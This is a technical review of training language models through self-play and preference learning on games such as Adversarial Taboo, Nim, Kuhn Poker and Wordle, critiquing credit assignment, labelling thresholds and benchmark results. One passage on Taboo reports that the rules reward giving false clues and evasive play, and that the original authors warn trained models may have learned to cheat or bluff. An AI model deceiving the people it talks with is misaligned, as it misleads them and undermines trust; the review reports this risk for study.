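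5. The updated model played a new set of games. Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds of self-play in all.

The instruction data came from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions and answers generated with GPT-3. The model's parameters stayed fixed while it generated a round of games, because writing whole conversations is slow and updating the model mid-round would have been very inefficient.

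### Credit for each turn

The result has to be divided among the winner's turns. Cheng and colleagues assumed that later turns matter more, since they are closer to the defender's guess or mistake, and made the credit for each turn 0.8 times the credit for the next. In a game with $T$ turns per player, turn $t$ of the winner receives

$$r_t=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\,T-t}}{1-\gamma^{\,T}},\qquad \gamma=0.8$$

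The denominator makes the credits add up to 1. In a five-turn win, the turns receive 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.30. In a two-turn win, they receive 0.44 and 0.56. The published formula has $T+1$ in place of the last $T$, which looks like a slip because the credits in a five-turn win would then add up to only 0.91.

TD-Gammon handled credit assignment by learning to estimate the value of each position. SPAG doesn't learn these values. Cheng and colleagues set them all to zero, reasoning that two copies of the same model are equally strong. But equally strong players can still reach positions that favor one of them. In a sample game with the target "panda", the attacker described a black-and-white creature from China and later mentioned its love of bamboo. After that, the defender was surely more likely to win than lose, yet its correct guess earned the largest share of the credit.

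The two roles may also be unequal from the start. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 won fairly often as the defender but struggled as the attacker. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), which uses SPAG as a weaker baseline, points out another weakness of a fixed credit schedule, which is that coefficients set by hand may not suit a different game.

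### Why the losing turns were dropped

A policy-gradient method would normally also make the loser's turns less probable. Cheng and colleagues found that these turns' negative advantages (scores below the baseline) could make training unstable and damage the model's general language ability. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that lowering the probability of one reply doesn't determine which other replies become more likely, and many of those are nonsense.

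They therefore trained the attacker's role only on games the attacker won, and the defender's role only on games the defender won. Leaving out the penalty for drift, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacker wins}}\Bigl[\sum_t \rho_t\,r_t\Bigr]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{defender wins}}\Bigl[\sum_t \rho_t\,r_t\Bigr]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{instructions}}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

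Here $\rho_t$ is the probability of the winner's turn under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the copy that played the games. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.5, controls how much the instruction data influences training.

At the start of a round the two models are identical, so every $\rho_t$ equals 1. The first training step is the same as behavioural cloning of the model's own wins, except that each turn has the multiplier $r_t$ instead of 1. SPAG is therefore closer to repeated imitation than a reader might expect from the term "reinforcement learning".

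Imitating wins can still improve a policy. In five-stone Nim with random play, opening by taking two stones wins 75% of games and opening by taking one wins 37.5%. If a player chooses each opening half the time, two-thirds of its wins begin with taking two, so a policy that copied those wins exactly would take two stones two-thirds of the time. If later moves stayed random, the share would rise to four-fifths after a second round and eight-ninths after a third.

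This works because the same position occurs many times, so training on good moves can make bad ones less likely. SPAG plays only one game per word in each round, and two conversations rarely follow the same course. When the defender loses by saying "momentum", the data contain no better reply to the same question. Training makes the attacker's questions more probable but doesn't directly discourage the defender's answer. The model can avoid repeating the mistake only if what it learns from defenders' wins in other games generalizes. KTO could have used the losing answer as an undesirable example.

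Training on lost games isn't always harmful. Wang and colleagues gave losers a reward of −1 in the same game and trained newer models with PPO and GRPO. GRPO remained stable on Taboo but often broke down on Cooperative RSA, a game in which a speaker reveals an object's features one at a time and a listener works out which object it is. Both players receive a higher reward for finishing quickly, and Wang and colleagues suspect that GRPO wrongly penalized successful games that were slower than average. They didn't compare training on all games with training on wins alone, so it isn't known how much discarding the defeats hurt SPAG's results.

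### How much self-play added

Cheng and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks. These include MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and ARC, a collection of questions in an easy and a challenging set. The overall score is the geometric mean of the eight results:

| Training so far | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the stages below | 49.17 | 54.21 |
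| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then instruction data | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Two rounds | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| Three rounds | 52.58 | 56.75 |

LLaMA gained 3.4 points. Imitation and instruction data without self-play produced 2.0 of them, which leaves about 1.4 for the three rounds of self-play. Self-play accounts for just under 1 point of Baichuan's 2.5-point gain.

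Even these smaller figures may overstate the gain from self-play. Each round also included instruction data, so the three-round model was trained on that data repeatedly. When Cheng and colleagues compared the model without self-play to the one-round model, the difference was only 0.5 points for LLaMA and 0.3 for Baichuan. But extra instruction data probably can't explain the later gains. When the researchers trained LLaMA on Alpaca alone, its score peaked at 50.82 after two passes and then fell. Baichuan's score fell with every pass, from 54.21 to 51.79 after three.

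After three rounds, LLaMA scored higher on all eight benchmarks than the version trained only on imitation and instruction data, and Baichuan scored higher on seven. The largest differences were about 2 points, for LLaMA on the harder ARC set and for Baichuan on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading comprehension.

It is hard to tell how much of this is noise. Cheng and colleagues state in the published version's checklist that they reported no error bars because training was too expensive. Some scores are clearly sensitive to small changes in training. On MMLU, one of the eight benchmarks behind the average, LLaMA scored 35.17 after one pass over Alpaca and 44.17 after two.

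Baichuan's MMLU score fell from 59.00 to 57.75 over the whole procedure. Self-play probably wasn't the main cause, since imitation plus instruction data without self-play gave a slightly lower score of 57.45. The score after imitation was 58.37. A single pass of training on Alpaca alone lowered it to 52.94.

When prompted to reason step by step, the original LLaMA model did better on some tests than the model trained with three rounds of self-play. It scored 38.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 34.94 for the self-play model, and also did better on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. SPAG had the higher average, but changing a prompt takes far less computing than training on 32 graphics processors, as Cheng and colleagues did.

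The models also got better at Taboo itself. On 168 everyday words, their win rate against GPT-4 rose with each round of self-play. These games don't show much about unfamiliar words, because such common nouns probably also appeared in the 50,000-word training list. The win rates exclude games in which a player broke the rules, so they don't show how often the models broke them.

### Does the competition matter?

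Cheng and colleagues argue that the adversarial rules help explain the gains. For comparison, they trained LLaMA on two games without an adversary. In 20 Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions to identify it. Guess My City is similar, but the answer is a city and the guesser can also ask open questions. After one round of self-play, the model trained on 20 Questions scored 47.79 and the one trained on Guess My City scored 48.78, both below the original model's 49.17.

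The fair comparison is with one round of Taboo, not three:

| Game | After imitation | After one round of self-play | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | 46.43 | 47.79 | +1.36 |
| Guess My City | 49.46 | 48.78 | −0.68 |
| Adversarial Taboo | 50.22 | 51.69 | +1.47 |

Most of the gap between Taboo and 20 Questions existed after imitation, before self-play began. Self-play then improved the score by nearly the same amount in both games, even though only one is competitive. Some of that gain could come from the instruction data in the SPAG loss, which applied to all three games. Even so, the figures for 20 Questions are little evidence that having an opponent made self-play more useful.

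The amount and variety of data differed too. For each comparison game, Cheng and colleagues used 20,000 existing GPT-4 dialogues and generated 10,000 games of self-play. Taboo had games on up to 50,000 different words, such as "arbitration" and "eclipse". Guess My City is only about cities, and the researchers suggest that this narrow range of topics is probably why self-play made the model worse. That explanation is sensible, but it weakens the argument for competition, because a cooperative game with broader topics might have done as well as Taboo. A better test would compare Adversarial Taboo with a cooperative version that used the same words, number of games and amount of training.

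Wang and colleagues come closer to such a test. They trained two newer models to imitate dialogues from several games, including 23,000 of the GPT-4 games from SPAG. They then measured the models on seven tasks from γ-Bench, which puts models into classic situations from game theory, such as auctions and dividing treasure among pirates:

| Games imitated | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
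| None | 51.53 | 57.75 |
| 20 Questions | 55.19 | 55.09 |
| Guess My City | 53.37 | 55.24 |
| Competitive Taboo | 56.47 | 58.03 |
| Cooperative RSA | 56.54 | 58.50 |
| Taboo and RSA | 57.23 | 60.96 |

The first row is recalculated from the seven task scores because the published averages of 51.90 and 51.49 don't match them. With the corrected average, imitating Taboo games raises Qwen's score by 0.3 points, compared with 6.5 points using the published average.

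Cooperative RSA did slightly better than Taboo on both models, and both games did better than the two guessing games. Wang and colleagues suggest that Cooperative RSA puts more emphasis on working out how the other player reasons. If so, the games may help because they require a player to anticipate another, whether an opponent or a partner. The evidence for this is thin, because the differences between RSA and Taboo are below half a point, and the datasets differ in size and in how the researchers made them. γ-Bench measures strategic decisions, so these results neither confirm nor refute SPAG's gains on general reasoning.

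### Dependence on GPT-4

AlphaGo Zero inspired Cheng and colleagues, who wrote that their results bring language models closer to an "AlphaGo Zero moment". The comparison is loose because AlphaGo Zero started from random play, while SPAG started with pretrained models that had already copied a stronger model's winning turns. GPT-4 also rewrote the prompts, and GPT-3 supplied the answers in the instruction data.

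The researchers needed GPT-4 because the open models didn't reliably follow the rules, and a game full of violations produces few useful labels. Imitating more than about 5,000 GPT-4 games brought little further improvement on the benchmarks. But the researchers did not report a version without the imitation stage, so their results don't show whether self-play could have worked without a stronger model to copy.

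Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Llama with data from GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Imitation again produced most of the gain, raising the γ-Bench average by about 5 points, and ordinary PPO on Taboo then added 0.2. On Qwen, imitation added only 0.3 points and PPO then added 1.9.

Their own method, Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), did better. It adds a term to the PPO update that estimates how a change in one player's policy will affect the other player's next update, and how that update will affect the first player's reward. After Taboo training with FoPO, Llama averaged 59.13 and Qwen averaged 61.66, both about 2 points above PPO. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore matter at least as much as the decision to use self-play.

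### Shorter games and possible bluffing

As SPAG training progressed, games took fewer turns and the players' messages became shorter. This may partly reflect skill, since a better defender needs fewer clues. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their reward design also encourages short games. The total credit for a win is always 1, so a quick win splits it among fewer turns. The only turn of a one-turn win receives the full 1, while the last turn of a five-turn win receives 0.30. A model trained this way gets less practice at long conversations, which might limit how much it learns about sustained reasoning from the game.

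The rules also allow dishonest play. Because a wrong guess loses, an attacker can win by giving false clues that lead the defender to the wrong word. The text check looks only for forms of the target word, so it can't detect a lie. A defender can also play safe by saying almost nothing. In the panda game, which came from the model after imitation, the defender replied to the first two clues by asking for more and then guessed correctly. This was legal and avoided any risk of saying the word by accident.

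Nobody knows whether self-play made such tactics more common. Cheng and colleagues say they did not sufficiently study the training's harmful effects and that the models may have learned to cheat or bluff. They urge other developers to check models trained on adversarial games as thoroughly as possible. The benchmarks they used can't show whether the tactics became more common, because a model could become more deceptive in conversation without losing accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

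### Adversarial games after SPAG

Later researchers have kept the adversary but often replaced the hidden word with a reasoning problem. In *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky" generator produces faulty reasoning steps and a critic tries to catch them. With the critic's help, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 85.2% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 82.0% when it used a majority vote among its own answers. *SPC* also warns that a critic may learn nothing new if the game is too one-sided. The same could happen to the attacker in Taboo if defenders win nearly every game, because training on winners would leave it few examples to learn from.

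*SAGE* has a Setter write a programming or mathematics problem and predict the solution, which a Solver tries to find independently. The Setter earns a positive reward only if its own answer is correct and the Solver fails. This rule discourages both impossible and easy problems, and in the programming version a computer checks the answer by running the code. Winning therefore depends more directly on correct reasoning than in Taboo, where a defender can lose by giving the right answer in the wrong form. *SPIRAL* (2025) instead uses simple zero-sum games, including tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker.

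Ordinary Taboo remains difficult for some language models. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models on the game. Methods that made the models avoid forbidden words affected how well their clues conveyed the target, and the models were still much worse than people at guessing.

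## Six board and betting games: labelling single moves and choosing the opponent

SPAG split the credit for a win by a fixed schedule, so a blunder near the end of a won game earned more than a good move near the start. In games with few positions, the same position comes up in many matches, so a program can evaluate each move from it more directly by counting how often that move led to a win.

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on such counts in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*. They called the method SCO-PAL, for Step-level Policy Optimization through Play-And-Learn. Training with it raised the model's average win rate in six games from 32.17% to 50.08%, although the model still lost nearly every board game to a strong search program. The researchers also compared opponents of different strengths and concluded that the model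 learned most from playing itself.

### The games and the training

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, collected ten games for testing language models. SCO-PAL uses six of them, all zero-sum:

- **Tic-Tac-Toe** and **Connect Four**, in their usual forms.
- **Breakthrough**, in which players advance pieces on a board three squares wide and eight long, and the first to reach the far row wins.
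- **Nim**, with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 matches. A player takes any number from one pile, and whoever takes the last match loses.
- **Kuhn Poker**, with a deck of three cards. Each player gets one card and can bet or pass. Passing after the opponent has bet loses the hand, and otherwise the higher card wins.
- **Liar's Dice**, with one hidden die per player. The players make rising claims about the two dice until one challenges the other.

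The model is Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. Training has five steps:

1. The model plays 1,000 games of each kind against a chosen opponent, which in the main version is a copy of itself. The players take turns going first.
2. For each position and move, a program calculates the share of games containing that move which the player went on to win.
3. Moves with a share above 0.5 count as good and the rest as bad.
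4. Behavioural cloning trains the model to imitate the good moves.
5. KTO, the method that learns from single good and bad marks, then trains it on both kinds of move, with weights that give the two classes equal influence overall.

The program also duplicates moves from games that produced few and drops some from games that produced many, so that no game dominates the training. Unlike SPAG, SCO-PAL keeps the bad moves. Running cloning and KTO one after the other gave an average win rate 4.59 points higher than combining them in a single loss. Zhang and colleagues also found that cloning only the good moves worked better than cloning every move from won games.

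### Counting wins for each move

The label for move $a$ in position $s$ starts from the ratio

$$r(s,a)=\frac{N_{\text{win}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

where $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of times the player made this move in this position and $N_{\text{win}}$ the number of those games that the player won. An appendix gives a slightly different formula, in which each tie counts as half a win.

The two formulas can label the same move differently. Suppose the opponent opens a game of Tic-Tac-Toe in the centre and the model replies in a corner. Over 40 such games, the model wins 18, ties 10 and loses 12. The first formula gives 18/40 = 0.45, so the reply is labelled bad. The second gives (18 + 5)/40 = 0.575, so it is labelled good. The second label makes more sense, because a tie is the best possible result in Tic-Tac-Toe against an opponent who makes no mistakes.

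Counting results over many games makes these labels more accurate than using a single result, but the share is unreliable when a move occurs in only a few games. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), which deals with step-by-step reasoning, treats the chance of success after each step as a hidden quantity that can only be estimated from a limited number of trials. The same applies to moves. If a move really wins 60% of the time, its label will be wrong 40% of the time when it occurs in one game, 32% when it occurs in five and 15% when it occurs in 25.

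Playing more games doesn't remove every error. *SCAN* (2025) points out that success shares of this kind measure how likely the model finishing the task is to succeed, not whether the step was correct. SCO-PAL can therefore label a move good even if it wins only against weak play, as in the earlier Nim position with three stones.

### A threshold that ignores the position

Comparing every move with 0.5 causes another problem, because a move's win share depends on the position as well as the move. Here are invented counts for two positions, one favourable and one unfavourable, in which the model tried two moves 40 times each:

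| Position | Move | Wins in 40 games | Share | SCO-PAL label | Better move in the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | A | 36 | 0.90 | good | A |
| Favourable | B | 24 | 0.60 | good | |
| Unfavourable | C | 12 | 0.30 | bad | C |
| Unfavourable | D | 4 | 0.10 | bad | |

SCO-PAL trains the model to play move B, which wins only two-thirds as often as A, and to avoid move C, which triples the chance of surviving a bad position. The cloning stage has no examples from that bad position, so it teaches nothing about defending. KTO then lowers the probability of both C and D without indicating what to play instead.

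The same difficulty arises in mathematical reasoning. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe a search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest chance of success. In their example, the search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because it started from a promising state, and discards one that raises the chance by 0.20 from a worse state. They propose subtracting a baseline, as policy-gradient methods do, so that a step's score is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it.

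If the two moves in each position in the table are equally common, the baseline is 0.75 in the favourable position and 0.20 in the unfavourable one. Moves A and C then score +0.15 and +0.10, while B and D score −0.15 and −0.10. Setlur and colleagues report that adding this measure of progress to the final result worked better than using the success shares, both in search and in reinforcement learning.

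*GenPRM* (2025) divides the two chances instead of subtracting them. Move C then scores 1.5 and move B 0.8, so a cut-off of 1 would label both correctly. But in *GenPRM*'s experiments on reasoning steps, a strict cut-off of 1 gave unsatisfactory results, and the method uses an adjustable threshold. *AgentPRM* (2025), which scores the actions of language models in longer tasks, uses both a step's chance of leading to success and the progress it makes.

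### KTO and DPO on game data

DPO, which learns from preference pairs, avoids the threshold problem if both moves in a pair come from the same position. The table gives two correct pairs, A over B and C over D. But pairs cover fewer moves than KTO's single-move labels, because the model must have tried at least two moves in the same position to form a pair.

Zhang and colleagues found that KTO gave an average win rate 9.56 points higher than DPO, and they credit KTO's wider coverage. That is plausible but may not fully explain the gap. If the comparison is with SCO-PAL's full score of 50.08, DPO reached only about 40.5, below the 43.50 from plain cloning of won games. A shortage of pairs should limit how much DPO adds to cloning, but it shouldn't make the model worse.

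Noisy labels may have favoured KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect KTO to work better than DPO unless the preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and moves that occur in only a handful of games have noisy labels. The learning rate, which sets the size of training steps, may also matter. The best rate for KTO is usually two to ten times the best rate for DPO. For models with 8 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues give defaults of 0.0000005 for DPO and 0.000005 for KTO. SCO-PAL's KTO stage used 0.000001, a fifth of the KTO default and twice the DPO default, so a DPO run at the same rate might have been unstable.

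Another result from the same experiments suggests caution about any gap of this size. Zhang and colleagues also tried a Bayesian estimate of the win rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+w}{2+w+l}$$

where $w$ is the number of wins and $l$ the number of losses. The added constants pull small samples towards 0.5. A move with one win and no losses gets 0.67 instead of 1. They can never pull an estimate past 0.5, however, so at that threshold a move is good exactly when it has more wins than losses. The win share with ties counted as half gives the same answer for every move. Even if ties count as non-wins, the two methods agree in Breakthrough, Nim, Kuhn Poker and Liar's Dice, where ties can't happen.

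Training on the Bayesian labels nevertheless gave an average of 36.77, compared with 50.08 for the ordinary win share. The researchers attribute this to the Bayesian method's need for more data and its sensitivity to its settings, but neither would matter if the labels were the same. Perhaps they used a different threshold for the Bayesian labels. If they didn't, two training runs on nearly identical labels differed by 13 points, and KTO's 9.56-point advantage could be largely luck.

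A cleaner test would train KTO only on moves that also appear in DPO's pairs, so that both methods learn from the same data. Another useful test would train KTO on labels that compare each move with the average for its position. This would keep most of the coverage and remove the threshold problem.

### Why the positions have to repeat

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on that kind of comparison. The method extends GRPO, which scores whole attempts at a task against one another. It also finds identical situations in the attempts, groups the actions the model took in each, and scores every action against its group's average.

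One example comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one attempt, the model clicks the wrong product on a page of search results, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In another, it moves on to the next page and fails. All three actions started from the same page, so the method can rank them. It ranks the right product first, the wrong product second, because success came later and the method discounts delayed rewards, and moving to the next page last. If a situation occurs only once, the score for the whole attempt still provides some training signal. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method improved performance by more than 9% on WebShop and by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The method needs no extra attempts, and finding the repeated situations takes almost no time.

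Both this method and SCO-PAL depend on situations that recur. Kuhn Poker suits them well because a player can face only 12 situations, each combining one of three cards with one of four betting histories. Every hand contains two or three decisions, so 1,000 hands give an average of more than 160 decisions per situation. Nim has only 384 combinations of pile sizes. In games this small, a program can keep counts for almost every situation.

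Connect Four, by contrast, has more than four trillion possible positions, and 1,000 games of at most 42 moves can reach no more than 42,000 of them. Opening positions repeat across games, but many later ones occur in only one game. If a move was made only once, its win share is the result of that game, so for much of Connect Four SCO-PAL is labelling moves by who won. The prompts could also hide some repeats. In Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, they list each player's past moves without drawing the board, so the same position reached in a different order looks different unless the program allows for it.

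After two or three turns, practically every open conversation is unique. If a reply has 20 tokens and the model has just two plausible choices for each, there are already more than a million possible replies. *STAPO* (2026) therefore uses exact matching for structured situations and groups free text by similarity. Grouping by similarity produces larger groups, but their members may differ in ways that matter. For example, two conversations in Adversarial Taboo could be nearly the same except for the target word, so a guess that wins one would lose the other.

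### Choosing the opponent

The labels also depend on who sits on the other side of the board. Zhang and colleagues had the untrained model play against itself, against a random player and against Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) at six strengths. This version of MCTS works like AlphaZero's search but without a neural network. To decide which move to explore next, it looks for the highest value of

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

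where $n_i$ is the number of simulations that have tried move $i$, $w_i$ the number of those that won, and $N$ the total number of simulations. The first term is a win share like SCO-PAL's, except that MCTS compares moves from the same position. The second term favours moves that it has rarely tried, and the constant $c$, set to 2 here, controls how strongly. From each new position the program finishes the game with random moves. More simulations make it stronger, and the experiment used between 5 and 1,000 per move.

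The untrained model won 56.59% of its games against the random player and about half against itself. Against MCTS, its win rate fell from 35.24% at 5 simulations to 5.40% at 1,000. Self-play produced the most varied moves and the most even balance between good and bad labels. The researchers then trained a separate model on the data from each opponent, and the one trained on self-play had the highest average win rate. They argue that when one player is much stronger, it keeps winning in the same few ways, so the moves are less varied.

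However, part of the imbalance comes from the labelling rule. If the model wins 5.4% of its games, and won and lost games are equally long, at most about 11% of its moves can have a win share above 0.5. Nearly all its moves against the strongest program are therefore labelled bad, including the best available defence. Comparing moves within each position would still label some of them good, as long as the model won occasionally. The experiment supports self-play as the best source of data when the threshold is fixed at 0.5, but a different rule might narrow the gap.

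Setlur and colleagues found a related effect in mathematics, where they tested partial solutions by having another model finish them. A very weak model fails from nearly every step and a very strong one succeeds from nearly every step, so neither helps separate good steps from bad ones. Good and bad moves are easier to tell apart when a policy plays an equal opponent, because both can change the result.

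Self-play may also have produced more data. The model plays both sides in self-play but only one side against a search program. If the researchers recorded both sides, 1,000 games of self-play would have produced about twice as many of the model's moves as the same number of games against the program.

They tested whether the amount of data could explain the difference. They took the moves from games against MCTS at 5 simulations and copied random examples until the total matched that of self-play. The model trained on this larger set had a noticeably lower win rate than the one trained on the original data. The win rate fell by another 3% when they copied examples until the numbers of good and bad moves both matched self-play. So the size and balance of the dataset alone don't explain the advantage of self-play. But copying adds no new positions and makes it easier for the model to memorize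 the old ones, so playing several thousand more games against MCTS would have been a fairer test of whether more data helps.

Variety also depends on the model's temperature setting. At higher temperatures, the model chooses unlikely tokens more often. The number of different moves peaked at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, but above 0.7 the model increasingly produced moves that the game program couldn't read. Training worked best with games played at 0.7.

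Other evidence on opponents is mixed. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that a card-playing program learned more from playing its current self than from playing its earlier versions or a fixed opponent, even when it was tested against that same fixed opponent. But *GIFT* (2026) found that a stronger opponent can help. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on Tic-Tac-Toe against two larger models. Training against Qwen3-14B, which the paper describes as the stronger of the two, gave a success rate of 75%, compared with 46% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The comparison didn't include self-play.

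Models can also learn by copying strong players. Zhang and colleagues had two equally strong MCTS programs play each other and trained the model to imitate their good moves. The results improved as the programs got stronger, but only up to a point. The best teacher in this experiment was the weakest version, MCTS with 5 simulations. SCO-PAL with self-play after this imitation stage raised the win rate against MCTS with 1,000 simulations by 2.44 points.

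### Results against four opponents

The main test compares SCO-PAL with cloning of all moves from won games and with a version of SPAG adapted to the six games. All three used self-play. Each model then played about 100 games of each kind against four opponents, including a version of GPT-4 from April 2024:

| Opponent | Untrained | Cloning | SPAG | SCO-PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.40 | 42.58 | 40.31 | 54.76 |
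| GPT-3.5 | 42.09 | 53.52 | 50.51 | 64.84 |
| Random player | 52.44 | 67.68 | 65.98 | 70.15 |
| MCTS, 1,000 simulations | 5.75 | 10.22 | 10.00 | 10.57 |
| Average | 32.17 | 43.50 | 41.70 | 50.08 |

Cloning alone produced 11.3 of the 17.9 points that SCO-PAL gained. Its remaining advantage over cloning is uneven across the games, as these averages over the four opponents show:

| Game | Cloning | SCO-PAL | Difference |
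|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 27.15 | 52.66 | +25.51 |
| Breakthrough | 37.50 | 50.29 | +12.79 |
| Nim | 31.42 | 43.25 | +11.83 |
| Liar's Dice | 55.42 | 58.75 | +3.33 |
| Kuhn Poker | 49.00 | 42.50 | −6.50 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 60.50 | 53.05 | −7.45 |

SCO-PAL did worse than cloning in Kuhn Poker and Tic-Tac-Toe, where positions recur often and counting should work best. Its largest advantage was in Connect Four, where most later moves have a count of one. This pattern is hard to explain if accurate counts were responsible for the gain. Some of the Connect Four advantage arose because cloning lowered the model's win rate against GPT-3.5 in that game from 46.32 to 10.10. KTO's use of losing moves may have prevented a similar drop, but the experiments don't establish this.

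Direct matches show a smaller difference. SCO-PAL's win rate was 77.03% against the untrained model, 54.71% against the cloned one and 52.69% against SPAG, and the last result is close enough to 50% that it could be due to chance. The researchers report that SCO-PAL's advantages over cloning and SPAG in the main test are statistically significant (p = 0.0017 and 0.0110). But at the low temperature used for testing, many games may follow the same course, so 100 games may be less informative than they seem. SCO-PAL also raised the average of a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 32.18 to 45.80, so the improvement isn't limited to Qwen2.

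The model remained weak against strong search. Most of the rise from 5.75 to 10.57 comes from Kuhn Poker, where its win rate rose from 20.90 to 45.00. In the other five games, the average rose only from 2.7 to 3.7. Kuhn Poker is also the only one of the six games where MCTS is a doubtful standard, because Duan and colleagues found that GPT-4 could beat it there. In Nim, the trained model won no games against MCTS, even though it moved second in half of them and the second player can always win with perfect play. Its moves in Nim did improve in terms of regret (how much more a player could have gained by choosing differently), which fell from 0.0564 to 0.0378.

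In Kuhn Poker, SCO-PAL and the cloned model each scored exactly 45.00 against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and MCTS, and SPAG scored 45.00 against MCTS. Seven identical results against such different players are unlikely to be a coincidence. Every match may have used the same hundred deals, with players rarely folding, so that the cards decided the result. If so, the scores are a poor measure of skill. Against the random player, SCO-PAL won 35.00%, less than the untrained model's 39.06%.

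### New games, general knowledge and further rounds

Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on three games from GTBench that were not in its training, each time against a random player:

| Game | Untrained | SCO-PAL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind Auction | 71 | 67 |
| Pig | 88 | 92 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 37 | 60 |
| Average | 65 | 73 |

In Blind Auction, each player submits one sealed bid. In Pig, players roll a die repeatedly and lose the turn's points if they roll a one. The changes in these two games cancel out exactly, so the whole improvement in the average comes from Prisoner's Dilemma. With about 100 games each, both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

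That game is a poor test of transfer when the partner plays at random. Each player either stays silent or testifies against the other, and testifying always shortens one's own sentence. Duan and colleagues left random partners out of their own tests of the game because they considered the results meaningless. If the player with the shorter sentence wins and a tie counts as half, always testifying would score 75 in a single round against a random partner, and always staying silent would score 25. The rise from 37 to 60 could simply mean that the model testifies more often. Training on six zero-sum games might well teach that habit, but testifying more often isn't evidence of better reasoning.

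On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the model scored 70.54% before training and 70.65% afterwards, so the training had no visible effect on its general knowledge.

In the second round, the model from the first round played the untrained model, and training on those games produced a better model. In the third round, that model played the first-round model, and the average win rate fell slightly. The researchers blame overfitting, in which repeated training narrows the range of strategies a model uses. The choice of opponent may also have contributed, because the later rounds used an older version of the model instead of an exact copy, and the researchers' own experiment had found equal opponents most useful.

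## Word-guessing games: building matched pairs of better and worse play

In the board and betting games above, one decisive match shows both winning and losing play. Players in a cooperative game succeed or fail together, so a preference pair has to come from two separate games. Horst and colleagues built such pairs from Taboo, Wordle and other language games in *Playpen*, and used them to train Meta's Llama-3.1 models with DPO. The models had already learned to imitate successful games, and DPO made them worse at playing.

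### Games without a loser

The games come from clembench, a benchmark in which a program passes messages between the players, enforces the rules and scores the result. The researchers trained on seven games:

- **Taboo**, in its cooperative form, where one player describes a word and the other has three guesses.
- **Wordle**, in which a player has six tries to find a five-letter word. A second version adds a clue, and a third adds a partner who comments on the guesses.
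- **Reference game**, in which one player describes one of three grids and the other picks it out.
- **Image game**, in which one player describes a grid of letters and the other redraws it.
- **Private-Shared**, in which one player answers questions, for example from a travel agent, and must keep track of what it has already revealed.

Seven other games tested transfer. They include GuessWhat (a guessing game with yes-or-no questions), MatchIt (in which two players work out whether they have the same picture), a text adventure and three games about exploring a map. Codenames is the only game with an opposing team.

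The measure of success, called the clemscore, multiplies two averages:

$$\text{clemscore}=\frac{\text{average \% of games played validly}\times\text{average quality}}{100}$$

A game is invalid if the program aborts it, usually because a player broke a format rule or ran out of turns. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model played 58.50% of the training games validly, with an average quality of 33.15. Multiplying the two gives a combined score of 19.39.

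### Dialogue pairs and turn pairs

The researchers took their training data from clembench's public archive of games played by many language models, not from self-play. They began with behavioural cloning on about 2,100 records of successful games, split into 7,079 examples, and stopped this stage early because longer training generalized less well. They then used DPO on one of two kinds of pair.

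A dialogue pair consists of a successful game and a failed one that started from the same instance, such as the same target word and forbidden words. Everything after the instructions counts as a single response. A turn pair consists of the next turns from a successful game and a failed one that had the same history up to that point, with the successful game's turn preferred. There were 10,123 dialogue pairs and 87,626 turn pairs. Matching histories are easiest to find at the first turn, where the history is only the instructions, so the researchers capped first-turn pairs at 10,000 per game.

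Suppose two models play Wordle and the target is "night". Their first four guesses are identical, and the feedback leaves only "light", "might", "night" and "sight". Each has two guesses left:

| | Fifth guess | Sixth guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | light | night | success |
| Game B | melon | sight | failure |

"Melon" is the better fifth guess, even though it can't be the answer. It tests M, L and N at once, so the feedback shows which of the four words is the target, and a careful player always wins on the sixth guess. A player who tries "light" instead wins only half the time, with a 1/4 chance on the fifth guess and a 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 chance on the sixth. Game B failed because the model ignored feedback showing that the word contains an N.

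The dialogue pair ranks all of Game A above all of Game B. The four shared guesses cancel out in the DPO loss, so training favours "light" and "night" over "melon" and "sight". Training should discourage "sight", but it also discourages "melon", which is a mistake.

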